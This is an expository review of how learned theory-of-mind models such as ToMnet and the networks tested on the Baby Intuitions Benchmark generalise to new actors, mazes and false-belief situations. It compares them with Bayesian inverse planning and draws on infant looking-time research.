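# How learned theory-of-mind models generalise beyond their training distribution

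## What a learned theory of mind is, and what counts as a new situation

A learned theory-of-mind model is a neural network trained to predict what another agent will do, want or believe. The idea draws on developmental psychology, which studies how infants and children come to understand other people. It competes with an older approach in which researchers write assumptions about rational behaviour into a computer model by hand. Learned models often predict well when the test resembles the training, but this doesn't establish how well they will predict with agents, scenes and stories unlike those they trained on.

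Suppose an actor (the agent under observation) faces two toys, a ball on the left and a bear on the right, and goes to the ball eight times in a row. Then the toys swap places. An observer who inferred that the actor likes the ball expects it to go right, to the ball, while an observer who inferred a habit of going left expects it to go left, to the bear. Most adults would predict the ball, but the eight trips fit both rules equally well, and more trips with the toys in their original places would not help decide between them. To choose, the observer needs either other experience, in which the toys were not always in the same places, or an inductive bias, an assumption built into the observer that favours some generalisations over others.

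A network in training is in the same position. Training adjusts the network to reduce its prediction errors, and where object and place always coincide, it can get a perfect training score by tracking either one. If the place is easier to pick up, the network learns a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but has nothing to do with the actor's mind.

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned this case into a test for machines, with simple shapes moving around a grid seen from above. Object and place coincide only in the familiarisation trials, the eight clips of the actor's behaviour that come just before the test clip. In the thousands of background episodes used for training, the objects appeared in varied places. The training data therefore contained evidence that actors care about objects, but one of the three networks failed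 to apply it in the new setting and still predicted that the actor would go to the same place.

### Goals, beliefs and false beliefs

In most of this literature, theory of mind means the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. The term goes back to a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff, and psychologists have never fully agreed on its meaning. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) consulted a panel of 45 researchers and found that the term is used both for this ability and, more narrowly, for the use of everyday psychological knowledge (that different people want different things, say) to think about minds. They recommend keeping "theory of mind" for the narrower meaning and calling the ability "mentalizing". Machine-learning researchers still use the broad sense,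 which is probably safer for networks because the experiments measure predictions and don't establish what sort of knowledge produces them.

A goal is the object or outcome that an actor is trying to reach, and an actor shows a preference by picking one goal over an available alternative. A belief is what the actor takes to be true of the world. Behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs, but an observer can often predict it without considering beliefs, because an actor whose beliefs are correct acts according to how the world actually is. This stops working when the actor has a false belief, meaning one that the observer knows to be wrong.

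The standard test of whether an observer can account for a false belief is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted from a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket rather than the box has predicted from Sally's belief instead of the marble's real location. The experimenter also asks two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story. Of 27 typically developing children with an average age of about four and a half, 23 answered the belief question correctly on both trials.

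On the repeat trial, the marble went into the experimenter's pocket. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children in the study failed both trials, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was each time. The new hiding place showed that they were not avoiding the basket or sticking to the box. Other researchers have since disputed what the paper concluded about autism, but varying the situation to interpret errors is useful for networks too. A network's generalisation profile, the pattern of its successes and errors across different kinds of change, is more useful to know than any single score.

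Goals and beliefs also need separate tests. Gandhi and colleagues point out that BIB covers only reasoning about goals and intentional action, and that a benchmark for beliefs would be a further step. A network could therefore pass all of BIB without being tested on a false-belief problem like Sally's.

### Three kinds of observer

Trained networks get their assumptions about actors from examples. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) established this approach with ToMnet, a network that takes a few past episodes of an unfamiliar actor and predicts what that actor will do in a new maze. ToMnet has no built-in assumption that actors have goals. Its general assumptions about actors are stored in its learned weights and reflect the population it trained on, while its assumptions about a particular actor come from that actor's past episodes. Language models that answer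 questions about stories also learn their assumptions from examples, but their training text is so large and mixed that it is much harder to say what would count as new to them.

Bayesian models start from a planner, a program that works out what a roughly rational actor would do given some goal and some beliefs. Bayesian inverse planning infers which goals and beliefs would make that planner act as the actor did. A new maze changes the planner's input but not the method, which is the main reason to expect these models to generalise well. But the modeller decides what can be a goal. If the program lists the ball and the bear as possible goals but not "the left side", the model handles the swap easily because the modeller has already ruled out location as a goal. These models also need a scene already described in suitable terms. Gandhi and colleagues did not run one on BIB, explaining that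 extending the approach would require features that the benchmark does not supply. Rabinowitz and colleagues add that classical versions repeat computationally heavy inference for each actor, whereas a trained network makes a quick pass.

Experimenters cannot control what infants and children experience before a study. A nine-month-old has watched people reach for things for nine months, in addition to whatever evolution supplied. This makes any comparison of data between infants and networks uneven. Gandhi and colleagues suppose that infants need only eight clips of shapes in a grid, whereas networks get thousands. Those thousands partly substitute for the infant's months of experience, so the gap overstates how much more efficiently infants learn. Because nobody can specify an infant's training distribution, a situation can only be new relative to ordinary life and the familiarisation trials.

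### Training distributions and the ways of leaving them

The training distribution is the range of actors, scenes and questions from which a model's training examples come. Researchers traditionally test a network on a random share of the examples that they keep out of training. The network has not seen these test examples, but they come from the same range. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, describes how misleading such tests became. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. Meanwhile, researchers kept finding that models with excellent scores of this kind failed when the topic, the sentence structure or the phrasing of the task changed.

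Distribution shift is a systematic difference between training examples and test examples. Researchers create it deliberately with held-out scenarios, which are types of situation they keep out of training and use only for testing. Hupkes and colleagues separate shifts in which only the inputs change from shifts in which the right answer to the same input changes. Both can occur when a model predicts what an actor will do. A new maze changes the input, but an actor that wants the ball still walks towards it. A new kind of actor can change the right prediction from the same evidence. One step to the left strongly predicts the next step if the actor nearly always repeats itself, but only weakly if the actor is erratic.

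Six kinds of shift cover most of the experiments on theory of mind.

- A new actor of a familiar type. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 artificial actors of three "species" (blind, sighted without memory, sighted with memory) and tested it on 120 others from the same species, which differed only in the random seeds of their own training.
- A new type of actor. In a simpler experiment the same researchers trained ToMnet on one species, such as actors that nearly always repeat a single move, and tested it on another with more random habits.
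- A new layout. Random walls and objects make every test maze new to ToMnet, although the same generator produced the training mazes. BIB has a sharper version, in which a barrier that the actor had to walk around during familiarisation disappears or moves at test.
- A new combination of familiar elements. Some of BIB's training episodes show an actor travelling to a lone object, and others show an actor choosing between two objects right beside it. The preference test requires both at once, a choice between objects at a distance.
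- Deeper nesting of beliefs. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" has one level, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" has two. A model that trained on shallow questions may meet deeper ones.
- New wording or a new medium. The Sally-Anne test exists as a play with dolls, as a written story, and as a gridworld scene in which an actor's favourite object moves while out of the actor's sight.

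Passing a test under one of these shifts implies little about the others, because each shift separates different things that went together in training. A shortcut keeps working under any shift that preserves the coincidence it relies on. For example, Gandhi and colleagues gave every test to the same three networks, with the same training. All three scored above 99% on one test of whether an actor takes an efficient path. On the preference test, the two with a recurrent memory (a component that reads the clips in sequence) scored about 48%, which is no better than guessing. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the actor would go to the closer object. The rule "take the shortest route to the nearest object" works in a scene with one object and some walls, but it ignores what the actor likes.

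A model can even improve under one shift while getting worse under another, so a gain on one test doesn't show that it has improved generally. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), further training on a set of stories called ExploreToM raised a three-billion-parameter language model's accuracy on stories of that kind from 49.5% to over 93%. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM, which has more deeply nested questions, fell from 38.5% to under 33%. The two datasets also differ in wording, so nesting may not explain the whole fall.

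### Measuring surprise in infants and in networks

Violation-of-expectation tests work for observers that cannot say where Sally will look, such as infants and networks that output video frames. They compare the observer's surprise at a plausible outcome and at an implausible one. Researchers measure an infant's surprise by looking time. The infant watches an event repeatedly, then sees the two outcomes, and each trial runs until the infant looks away for about two seconds. Longer looking at the implausible outcome suggests that the infant expected the other one.

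The ball-and-bear case comes from a 1998 study of this type by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants watched a person reach for one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The toys then swapped places, and the person reached either along the old path to the other toy or along a new path to the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when she grasped the other toy. Five-month-olds did too, but the difference was smaller. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, the nine-month-olds did not look longer at the change of toy.

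*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes later experiments by Luo and Baillargeon which suggest that the infants were responding to what the person wanted, and not just to a change in which toy the hand touched. If the second toy was absent during the repeated reaches, or hidden from the person reaching, infants looked equally at both outcomes. The grasps were the same in every version, so infants who tracked only what the hand touched would have looked the same way each time. The versions differed in whether the reaches revealed a choice. Margoni and colleagues say openly that they favour interpretations that credit infants with this kind of understanding, but the results of this control are hard to explain without one.

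Others have doubted the whole looking-time method, arguing that the effects are noise from small samples or a response to visual change. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected than at expected events, a standardised effect of 0.29. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at expected but visually new events than at the last familiar one. Different factors predicted the two effects, which counts against the idea that surprise is only a response to visual novelty. The evidence on publication bias was mixed, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. Even an effect of 0.29 is small enough that one infant's looking time is weak evidence, and the findings concern group averages.

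Tests of networks use prediction error instead of looking time. In BIB, the network receives the eight familiarisation trials and then predicts the test clip step by step, either the next video frame or the actor's next move. Its largest error at any step counts as its surprise at the clip. Gandhi and colleagues chose the largest error because alternatives such as the average gave lower scores, so the choice favours the networks. Following infant research, they also typically made the implausible clip look more like the familiarisation trials than the plausible clip does. An observer that responds only to visual change will therefore tend to find the plausible clip more surprising.

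The network is scored on pairs of clips, and is right about a pair if its error is larger for the implausible clip. Chance is 50%, even though the actor can move in eight directions at every step, because errors unrelated to plausibility would be larger for the implausible clip half the time. A score far below 50% means the network's predictions are consistently wrong. The network that predicted the place rather than the object scored 26.3% on the preference test, so in roughly three pairs out of four its error was larger when the actor went to the object the actor had always chosen.

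Pairwise accuracy and looking time are on different scales, though. A network's 80% is a percentage of clip pairs, and an infant study's two seconds is an average over a group of babies, so it makes little sense to ask which is higher. The two measures can still be compared on which of two outcomes the observer found harder to reconcile with what came before.

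## What theory predicts when the situation is new

Bayesian inverse planning and learned networks both use an actor's past behaviour to make predictions. Their mathematics shows fairly clearly that inverse planning should fail when the modeller's assumptions about actors are wrong, and that a network should fail when new actors and scenes differ from those it trained on.

### Inferring a goal from a path

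Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand actions by running a planner in reverse. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, scene) ∝ P(actions | goal, scene) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so they add up to one. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of each goal before the actor has moved. The planner computes the other term, the probability that an actor with that goal would have acted this way in this scene.

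Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give a version for actors moving around a grid. For each action a that the actor could take in state s, the planner computes Q(s, a), which is minus the cost of the cheapest path to the goal that starts with that action. The actor then picks an action with probability

P(a | s, goal) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

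where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β is the actor's efficiency. At β = 0 the actor moves at random, and as β grows it sticks ever more closely to the cheapest path. This rule, known as Boltzmann rationality, treats mistakes as noise, with expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

Suppose an actor stands in a corridor with object A to its left and object B to its right, and β = 1. If it wants A, stepping right makes its path 2 steps longer than stepping left, one step away and one back. If it wants B, stepping right makes its path 2 steps shorter. The probability of a step right is therefore 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, if the actor wants A, and 0.88 if it wants B. With equal priors, seeing a step right gives B a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. A second step right, with the same difference in path length, would raise this to 0.98.

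Suppose the modeller changes only the map, adding a wall so that the best way to A also starts with a step right, by the same margin of 2. An actor that wants A now steps right with probability 0.88 too. The planner therefore gives B a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.88) = 0.50, so the step is no longer evidence for either goal.

A network that trained in open corridors and learned "right means B" still gives B a probability of 0.88. No rule could have predicted better in its training scenes, where 88% of the actors that stepped right were heading for B. Scenes with a wall like this one would have penalised the rule, but the training data had none.

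### Adding what the actor believes

So far the actor knows the whole scene. To handle false beliefs, the observer has to treat the actor's picture of the scene as something else to infer. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, do this by adding more hidden variables. For a single action A, their equation is

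P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the prior over the actor's initial beliefs B₀, its desires D and the situation S. The next terms describe what the actor can see from where it stands (V), how that view updates B₀ to B₁, and which action the planner picks given B₁ and D.

The main example is a hungry student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck from his office, but he walks past it and around a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then turns back and goes to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model makes the same inference because few other combinations of belief and desire would make the walk worth the effort.

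Baker and colleagues compared the model with the average ratings of 16 adults on 73 scenarios of this kind. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version in which the actor always knows the truth, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. This makes sense, since an observer who can't imagine that the student expected a Mexican truck has trouble explaining why he went to look.

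A rival model with no planner, which mapped features of the actor's motion directly onto ratings, predicted beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77) but desires less well (0.62). In the second experiment, 176 adults had to work out from an actor's path where three hidden food carts stood. The planner-based model carried over to this new question, again reaching 0.91, but the motion model reached only 0.61, even after the researchers fitted 48 new weights to it.

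Two choices made the test easier for the planner, though. The researchers refitted β for the second experiment, changing it from 2.5 to 1.5. In the first, they left out five of the 78 scenarios they had generated because the behaviour in them was inconsistent with a rational actor, and a rational planner is least likely to generalise to such cases.

### What a network learns from many actors

Training pushes a network like ToMnet towards Bayesian predictions, even though it contains no planner and no explicit prior. Each round of training draws an actor from the population and gives the network some of that actor's behaviour, from which the network predicts the probability of each possible next action. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the actor took.

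Consider all the training cases in which the network has seen exactly one step left. Many different actors produced them. Some nearly always go left and others did so by chance, but the network cannot tell them apart, so it has to give them all the same prediction. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is simply how often each action came next across all these cases. That frequency is an average over actors, weighted by how probable each actor is given the history:

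P(next | history) ≈ Σ P(actor | history) × P(next | history, actor)

A Bayesian observer whose prior was the training population would compute the same thing. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) presents this result and credits it to a 2019 paper by Ortega and colleagues.

The result describes the best possible network, and a real one may fall short. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) says that the network must be able to represent the Bayesian solution and that training must find it. No known theorem guarantees success, according to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), but in practice networks trained this way often come close. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on prediction and gambling tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). Their trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational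 structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

A well-trained network is roughly Bayesian, with a prior that comes from its training data instead of from a modeller. "Learned" and "Bayesian" observers are therefore less different than they sound, and the network should make the same mistakes as a Bayesian observer with that prior.

### A Bayesian with the wrong prior

To see how large these mistakes can be, suppose every actor in a population has five possible actions (up, down, left, right and stay) and chooses among them with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. Each actor's probabilities are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. When its parameter α is 0.01, nearly every actor repeats a single action. When α is 3, most actors spread their choices widely.

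After seeing one action, an exact Bayesian observer assigns a probability of (1 + α)/(1 + 5α) to the same action coming next and α/(1 + 5α) to each of the others. An observer trained on the near-deterministic actors therefore predicts a repeat with probability 0.96, compared with 0.25 for one trained on the variable actors.

Now both observers see an actor go up once. The actor's true probabilities are 0.4 for up and 0.15 for each of the other actions. Error is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra penalty compared with an observer who knows the true probabilities. It is in nats here because the logarithms are natural. The first observer's error is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.962) + 0.6 × ln(0.15/0.0095), or about 1.30 nats, and the second's is about 0.05. If they had seen one of the actor's rarer actions instead, the errors would have been about 2.46 and 0.13.

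| Trained on | Probability of a repeat | Probability of each other action | Error on the 0.4/0.15 actor | Error on an actor that always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-deterministic actors (α = 0.01) | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Variable actors (α = 3) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

A cautious prior is no safer in general. In the last column, the observer trained on variable actors predicts poorly when an actor always repeats the same action, because one observed action is not enough evidence to outweigh its prior that actors vary.

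All of these numbers come from Bayes' rule, without a network. Exact Bayesian inference with the wrong prior produces the same errors, so a network that makes them, as ToMnet did when Rabinowitz and colleagues ran this experiment, may be doing its inference correctly. Training the network on a broader mix of actors would therefore help more than replacing it with exact inference under the same prior, which would leave the errors unchanged.

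One advantage of an exact Bayesian is that more evidence reliably corrects its prior. If the 0.4/0.15 actor takes 20 actions in exactly its true proportions, the error of a Bayesian that expected near-deterministic actors falls almost to zero. A network with the same training is not guaranteed to improve in this way. Near-deterministic actors almost never produce a varied run of 20 actions, so the network's predictions after such a run barely affected its training loss.

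Neither observer can learn the truth from more evidence if its prior gives the truth a probability of zero. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reports a similar problem in a network that learned to fit curves. Its training curves contained only three particular frequencies, and when it was later tested on curves containing other frequencies, it suppressed those frequencies. On simpler, linear problems, performance declined only gradually outside the training range. A modeller who leaves "the left side" off a planner's list of possible goals creates the same problem by hand.

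If no training scene contained a wall like the one in the corridor, the training data don't determine what a step right means beside it, so a network could give any answer there without raising its training penalty. A network that ignores walls would answer 0.88. Another network with the same training penalty might answer differently, depending on its inductive biases.

### What comes free and what has to be assumed

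A planner handles new maps and new combinations of goals and obstacles without further training, but the modeller has to supply the list of possible goals, the penalty for each action, what the actor can see and how the actor makes mistakes. A network learns how actors make mistakes from its data. For example, it can learn that the training actors are forgetful or always turn right at walls, even if nobody anticipated this. But it relies on new actors and scenes resembling those in the training mixture, and its designers may not know which similarities matter.

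Both observers therefore depend on an assumption about how actors turn goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone cannot supply this assumption. They split an actor into a reward function, which represents what the actor wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the actor wants.

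They argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. "The actor wants nothing and just behaves like this" and "the actor's only reward is for doing whatever it does" are both about as simple as an explanation can get. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that takes hardly any longer to describe, in which the actor wants the reverse and plans as badly as possible. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with informal arguments.

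How much this matters depends on what the observer has to do. The actor that went to the ball eight times may like the ball and plan well, or it may hate the ball and always choose what it likes least. Both explanations predict that it will follow the ball when the toys swap places, so an observer that only has to predict can use either. An observer that has to report what the actor wants, or help it, will get the actor's preference backwards if it chooses the wrong one. The "it just behaves like this" explanation is more of a problem for prediction, because the observer can't tell from eight identical trips whether "like this" means going to the ball or going left.

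Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observation. A planner has them built in, while a network trained on labelled goals or beliefs gets them indirectly from whoever chose the labels.

An observer who knows exactly what an actor wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an actor that maximises a known quantity and correctly understands the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Then some patients start taking a second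 drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. The AI could have learned either of two models of how the body works that match on everything observed so far. For these patients, the chances of a good outcome with the first and second treatments are 0.8 and 0.2 under one model, and 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. The observer doesn't know which model the AI learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

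Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a choice after a change like this. Watching the actor in several environments narrows the possibilities. If the actor knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour. The planner in the corridor avoided this problem only because the modeller assumed that the actor knew about the wall and how to get around it.

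### When the planner is wrong

No planner describes real actors perfectly, but an error in β alone matters fairly little. In the open corridor, a step right gives B a probability of 0.73 if β is 0.5 and 0.998 if β is 3. B is the better guess either way, but an observer who assumes β is 3 when it is 0.5 will be far too confident.

More general results agree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a wrong β leaves the inferred ranking of the actor's options unchanged. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wrong β as a change in the scale of the reward, and puts a limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the mismatch. In gridworld tests, *Q-based Variational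 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that slightly underestimating the actor's rationality was safer than overestimating it. Instead of fixing β, Tan and colleagues give it a prior and use the familiarisation trials to estimate how efficient the particular actor is.

Systematic mistakes are much harder to deal with because adjusting the amount of noise can't reproduce them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted actor in a gridworld with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. The actor looks no more than four steps ahead, so it sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one. If both rewards were within the actor's view, this observer would expect it to be about equally likely to choose either, but the actor would go straight to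 the larger one. Across simulated tasks, assuming the wrong kind of planner harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. An observer who knew what kind of mistakes the actor made could still infer its rewards reasonably well.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, though not necessarily the actor's own. The calculation therefore doesn't reveal that the model is wrong.

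Skalse and Abate prove that some tiny errors in an observer's assumptions can make the inferred reward badly wrong. One such assumption is the discount rate, which is how much less an actor values a reward for having to wait for it. If the assumed rate differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward can be off by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it almost unrelated to the true reward. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. They also show that very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour, so a small error in measuring behaviour can lead the observer to infer the wrong reward.

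These are worst cases over every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering fewer reward functions might avoid some of these cases, and theory-of-mind experiments usually do this, often by limiting the possible goals to two or three objects. Planners therefore probably look more robust in these experiments than they would be with real people, whose goals nobody can list in advance.

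A planner that gets people's behaviour wrong isn't always a flaw if the aim is to model human observers. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be rational even in areas where they aren't. In that case, a rational planner would predict observers' judgements correctly but actors' behaviour badly. A model can therefore generalise as a person would without generalising correctly, or the reverse.

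### The case for learning and the case for built-in structure

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue for learning mainly because they expect writing a planner by hand to become "increasingly intractable" as actors and environments become more complex. Their approach doesn't require actors to be close to optimal, and the network can predict what an actor will do without working out a reward function. They also want the speed of a trained network, since an observer has to make predictions about a new actor while still watching it. They don't want networks to start from nothing, though, and expect future versions to need some "gentle inductive biases".

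Advocates of built-in structure put more weight on transfer. Tan and colleagues attribute the weak results of neural networks on infant-style tests to the networks' minimal inductive biases, and contrast them with Bayesian models such as their own HBToM and the earlier BIPaCK. They say that such models generalise well within the environments they were designed for, often with little or no training. They also value these models because a planner's internal quantities correspond to preferences and goals, so a researcher can see why an action was scored as surprising. They acknowledge that the models are hard to engineer, and become harder as scenes get more realistic and goals more complex.

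The corridor example only partly supports this second argument. The planner handled the wall correctly because the modeller had given it an accurate map and the correct costs, and getting those from a video of a real kitchen would be most of the work. The two approaches can also be combined. Baker and colleagues suggest that deep networks could learn fast approximations to their model's inferences.

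Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, are sceptical of learning as researchers have mostly practised it, but they don't call for hand-written planners. They argue that no task strictly requires theory of mind, so no training objective can aim at it directly. A network is rewarded for solving the task, and it will take a shortcut if there is one. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment of their own, in which an artificial agent learned to go for food only when a dominant agent could not see the food. The dominant agent's position and direction relative to the food were enough to solve the task, so the learner could have succeeded without taking the other's perspective. A screen between the dominant agent and the food would distinguish the two explanations, as the wall did in the corridor.

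They list potential shortcuts for several other well-known experiments, including ToMnet's false-belief test, which a network might pass using only distances and positions. They say they haven't shown that any of the networks used these shortcuts. They add that adults also fall back on simple cues when busy with something else, so using a shortcut doesn't by itself make an observer unlike a human.

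Aru and colleagues would start with much more varied training, in open-ended environments where agents cooperate and compete at many tasks, since children don't learn about minds by taking the Sally-Anne test repeatedly. But they doubt that more data will be enough. Human infants have early biases towards faces, eyes and biological motion, and some areas of the human brain respond selectively to thinking about other minds. In image recognition, designers could build in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture. Nobody yet knows the equivalent for theory of mind. One candidate, built into a planner, is that an action's meaning depends on how much effort it takes compared with the alternatives, not on its direction, but this covers goals better than beliefs.

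They also want researchers to examine networks' internal representations instead of relying on task scores alone. If a network represents what another agent can see, researchers should be able to find that representation, remove it and check whether the network still solves the task. If it does, it was probably using a shortcut, or the removed representation wasn't needed for the task.

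## Neural observers tested in gridworlds

If the theory is right, a trained observer should predict well when new actors come from its training population and badly when they don't. Gridworlds are a good place to test this because researchers generate every actor and maze, so they know exactly what the training distribution contains. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran the first large set of such experiments with ToMnet, and many later networks are based on its design or compared against it.

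### How ToMnet works

ToMnet consists of three networks that train together. The character net reads the actor's past episodes, each a sequence of maze states and the actor's actions in them. It turns each episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total, called the character embedding, is only two to eight numbers long and holds everything the observer retains about this actor. The mental state net reads the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces a second summary laid out as a map of the maze.

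The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the actor will consume each object by the end of the episode, and a map of the squares the actor is likely to visit, in which later visits count for less.

Suppose an actor went to the pink object in four earlier mazes and has just walked past the green object in a new one. The character embedding should encode the actor's preference for pink, and the mental state net's summary should encode what has happened in the new maze. This division comes from the networks' different inputs and isn't explicitly enforced, since training penalises only errors in the final predictions.

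The mazes are 11 squares by 11, with a few random walls and four objects in random places. An actor can move in four directions or stay put. In most experiments, ToMnet was trained on two million batches of 16 examples. Its input includes the whole maze, even the parts the actor can't see, but not the actor's type, preferences or field of view. It has to infer these from the actor's behaviour.

### New actors and new mazes

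Rabinowitz and colleagues began with the random actors from the Dirichlet calculation above, training a separate ToMnet on 1,000 actors of each species. When tested on new actors of the same species, each ToMnet's predictions closely followed those of an exact Bayesian observer with the right prior. On a different species, its errors roughly matched those the calculation predicts. A ToMnet trained on a mix of near-deterministic and highly variable actors learned to infer which kind of actor it was observing.

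The next actors planned optimal routes to a preferred object. Most received a penalty of 0.01 per move, but a fifth received a penalty of 0.5 and so generally went to the nearest object. ToMnet was given a single past path. If the actor had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from any starting point. If the actor had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since an actor with the high penalty would have done the same whatever it preferred. A Bayesian planner would also make this distinction if the modeller had included a prior over the move penalty. ToMnet learned it from the data, but only because the training population contained both kinds of actor.

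In the test on 120 training actors and 120 held-out actors, the actors were neural networks that had learned by trial and error to reach a subgoal and then a preferred object. The table gives ToMnet's average penalty when predicting their next action, with and without its components. Lower is better, and an observer that gave all five actions equal probability would score 1.61.

| Version of ToMnet | Training actors, new episodes | Held-out actors |
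|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| With character net | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| With mental state net | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| With both | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The full network did almost exactly as well on actors it had never seen. A penalty of 0.73 means it typically gave the correct action a probability of about 0.48. When the researchers swapped character embeddings between actors, the penalty on held-out actors rose to 1.69, which is worse than uniform guessing, so the network was also using what it had inferred about the individual. The version without a character net did worse on new actors (0.98, up from 0.83), so the summary of past episodes may help with transfer as well as accuracy. However, that version's other two predictions were no worse on new actors.

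The held-out actors had the same architectures, rewards and training procedure as the training actors. For each species, the researchers trained actors from 33 random starting points and kept the 20 that earned the most reward. They split these at random into ten for training and ten for testing, so both groups excluded the less competent actors. They then made four versions of each actor by relabelling the objects, so that a network that preferred blue now behaved as if it preferred pink. The 120 held-out actors were therefore 30 separately trained networks in four versions each.

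Predicting actors in new mazes is harder than repeating memorised answers. ToMnet even separated the sighted actors without memory into those that follow walls clockwise and those that follow them anticlockwise, a distinction its designers hadn't noticed. But apart from the random actors, these experiments never tested it on a type of actor that was missing from training.

### Objects that move out of sight

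The false-belief experiments came closer to testing a new kind of situation. When an actor stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects had a 10% chance of instantly trading places. The actors saw only a square window around themselves, five squares wide in the main experiment, so they missed swaps more than two squares away. An actor that missed the swap headed back to where it had last seen its favourite object. ToMnet saw the whole maze, including the swap. The researchers trained it on 40 actors and tested it on 40 others.

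For a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, Rabinowitz and colleagues built mazes by hand in which the actor passed its favourite object, had to walk away to the subgoal, and could then return. They varied the length of the walk so that the objects swapped places either within or outside the actor's view. The actor's probability of turning back fell sharply when it could see the swap but didn't change when it couldn't, and ToMnet predicted both results. The researchers then repeated the comparison across randomly generated mazes, measuring how much a swap changed the actor's behaviour at each distance and how much ToMnet predicted it would change. The pattern was similar, and ToMnet also predicted that actors who had missed a swap would eventually correct course.

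However, ToMnet predicted that swaps outside the actors' window would still have some effect on their next steps, when they had none. Uncertainty about how far an actor could see can't easily explain this, because every actor in that experiment had the same five-square window.

The most surprising result was that a ToMnet whose training episodes contained no swaps produced qualitatively the same curves. The actors themselves had experienced swaps in their own training. In episodes without swaps, an object's location always matches where the actor last saw it, so the training data don't determine which of the two ToMnet should use when they differ.

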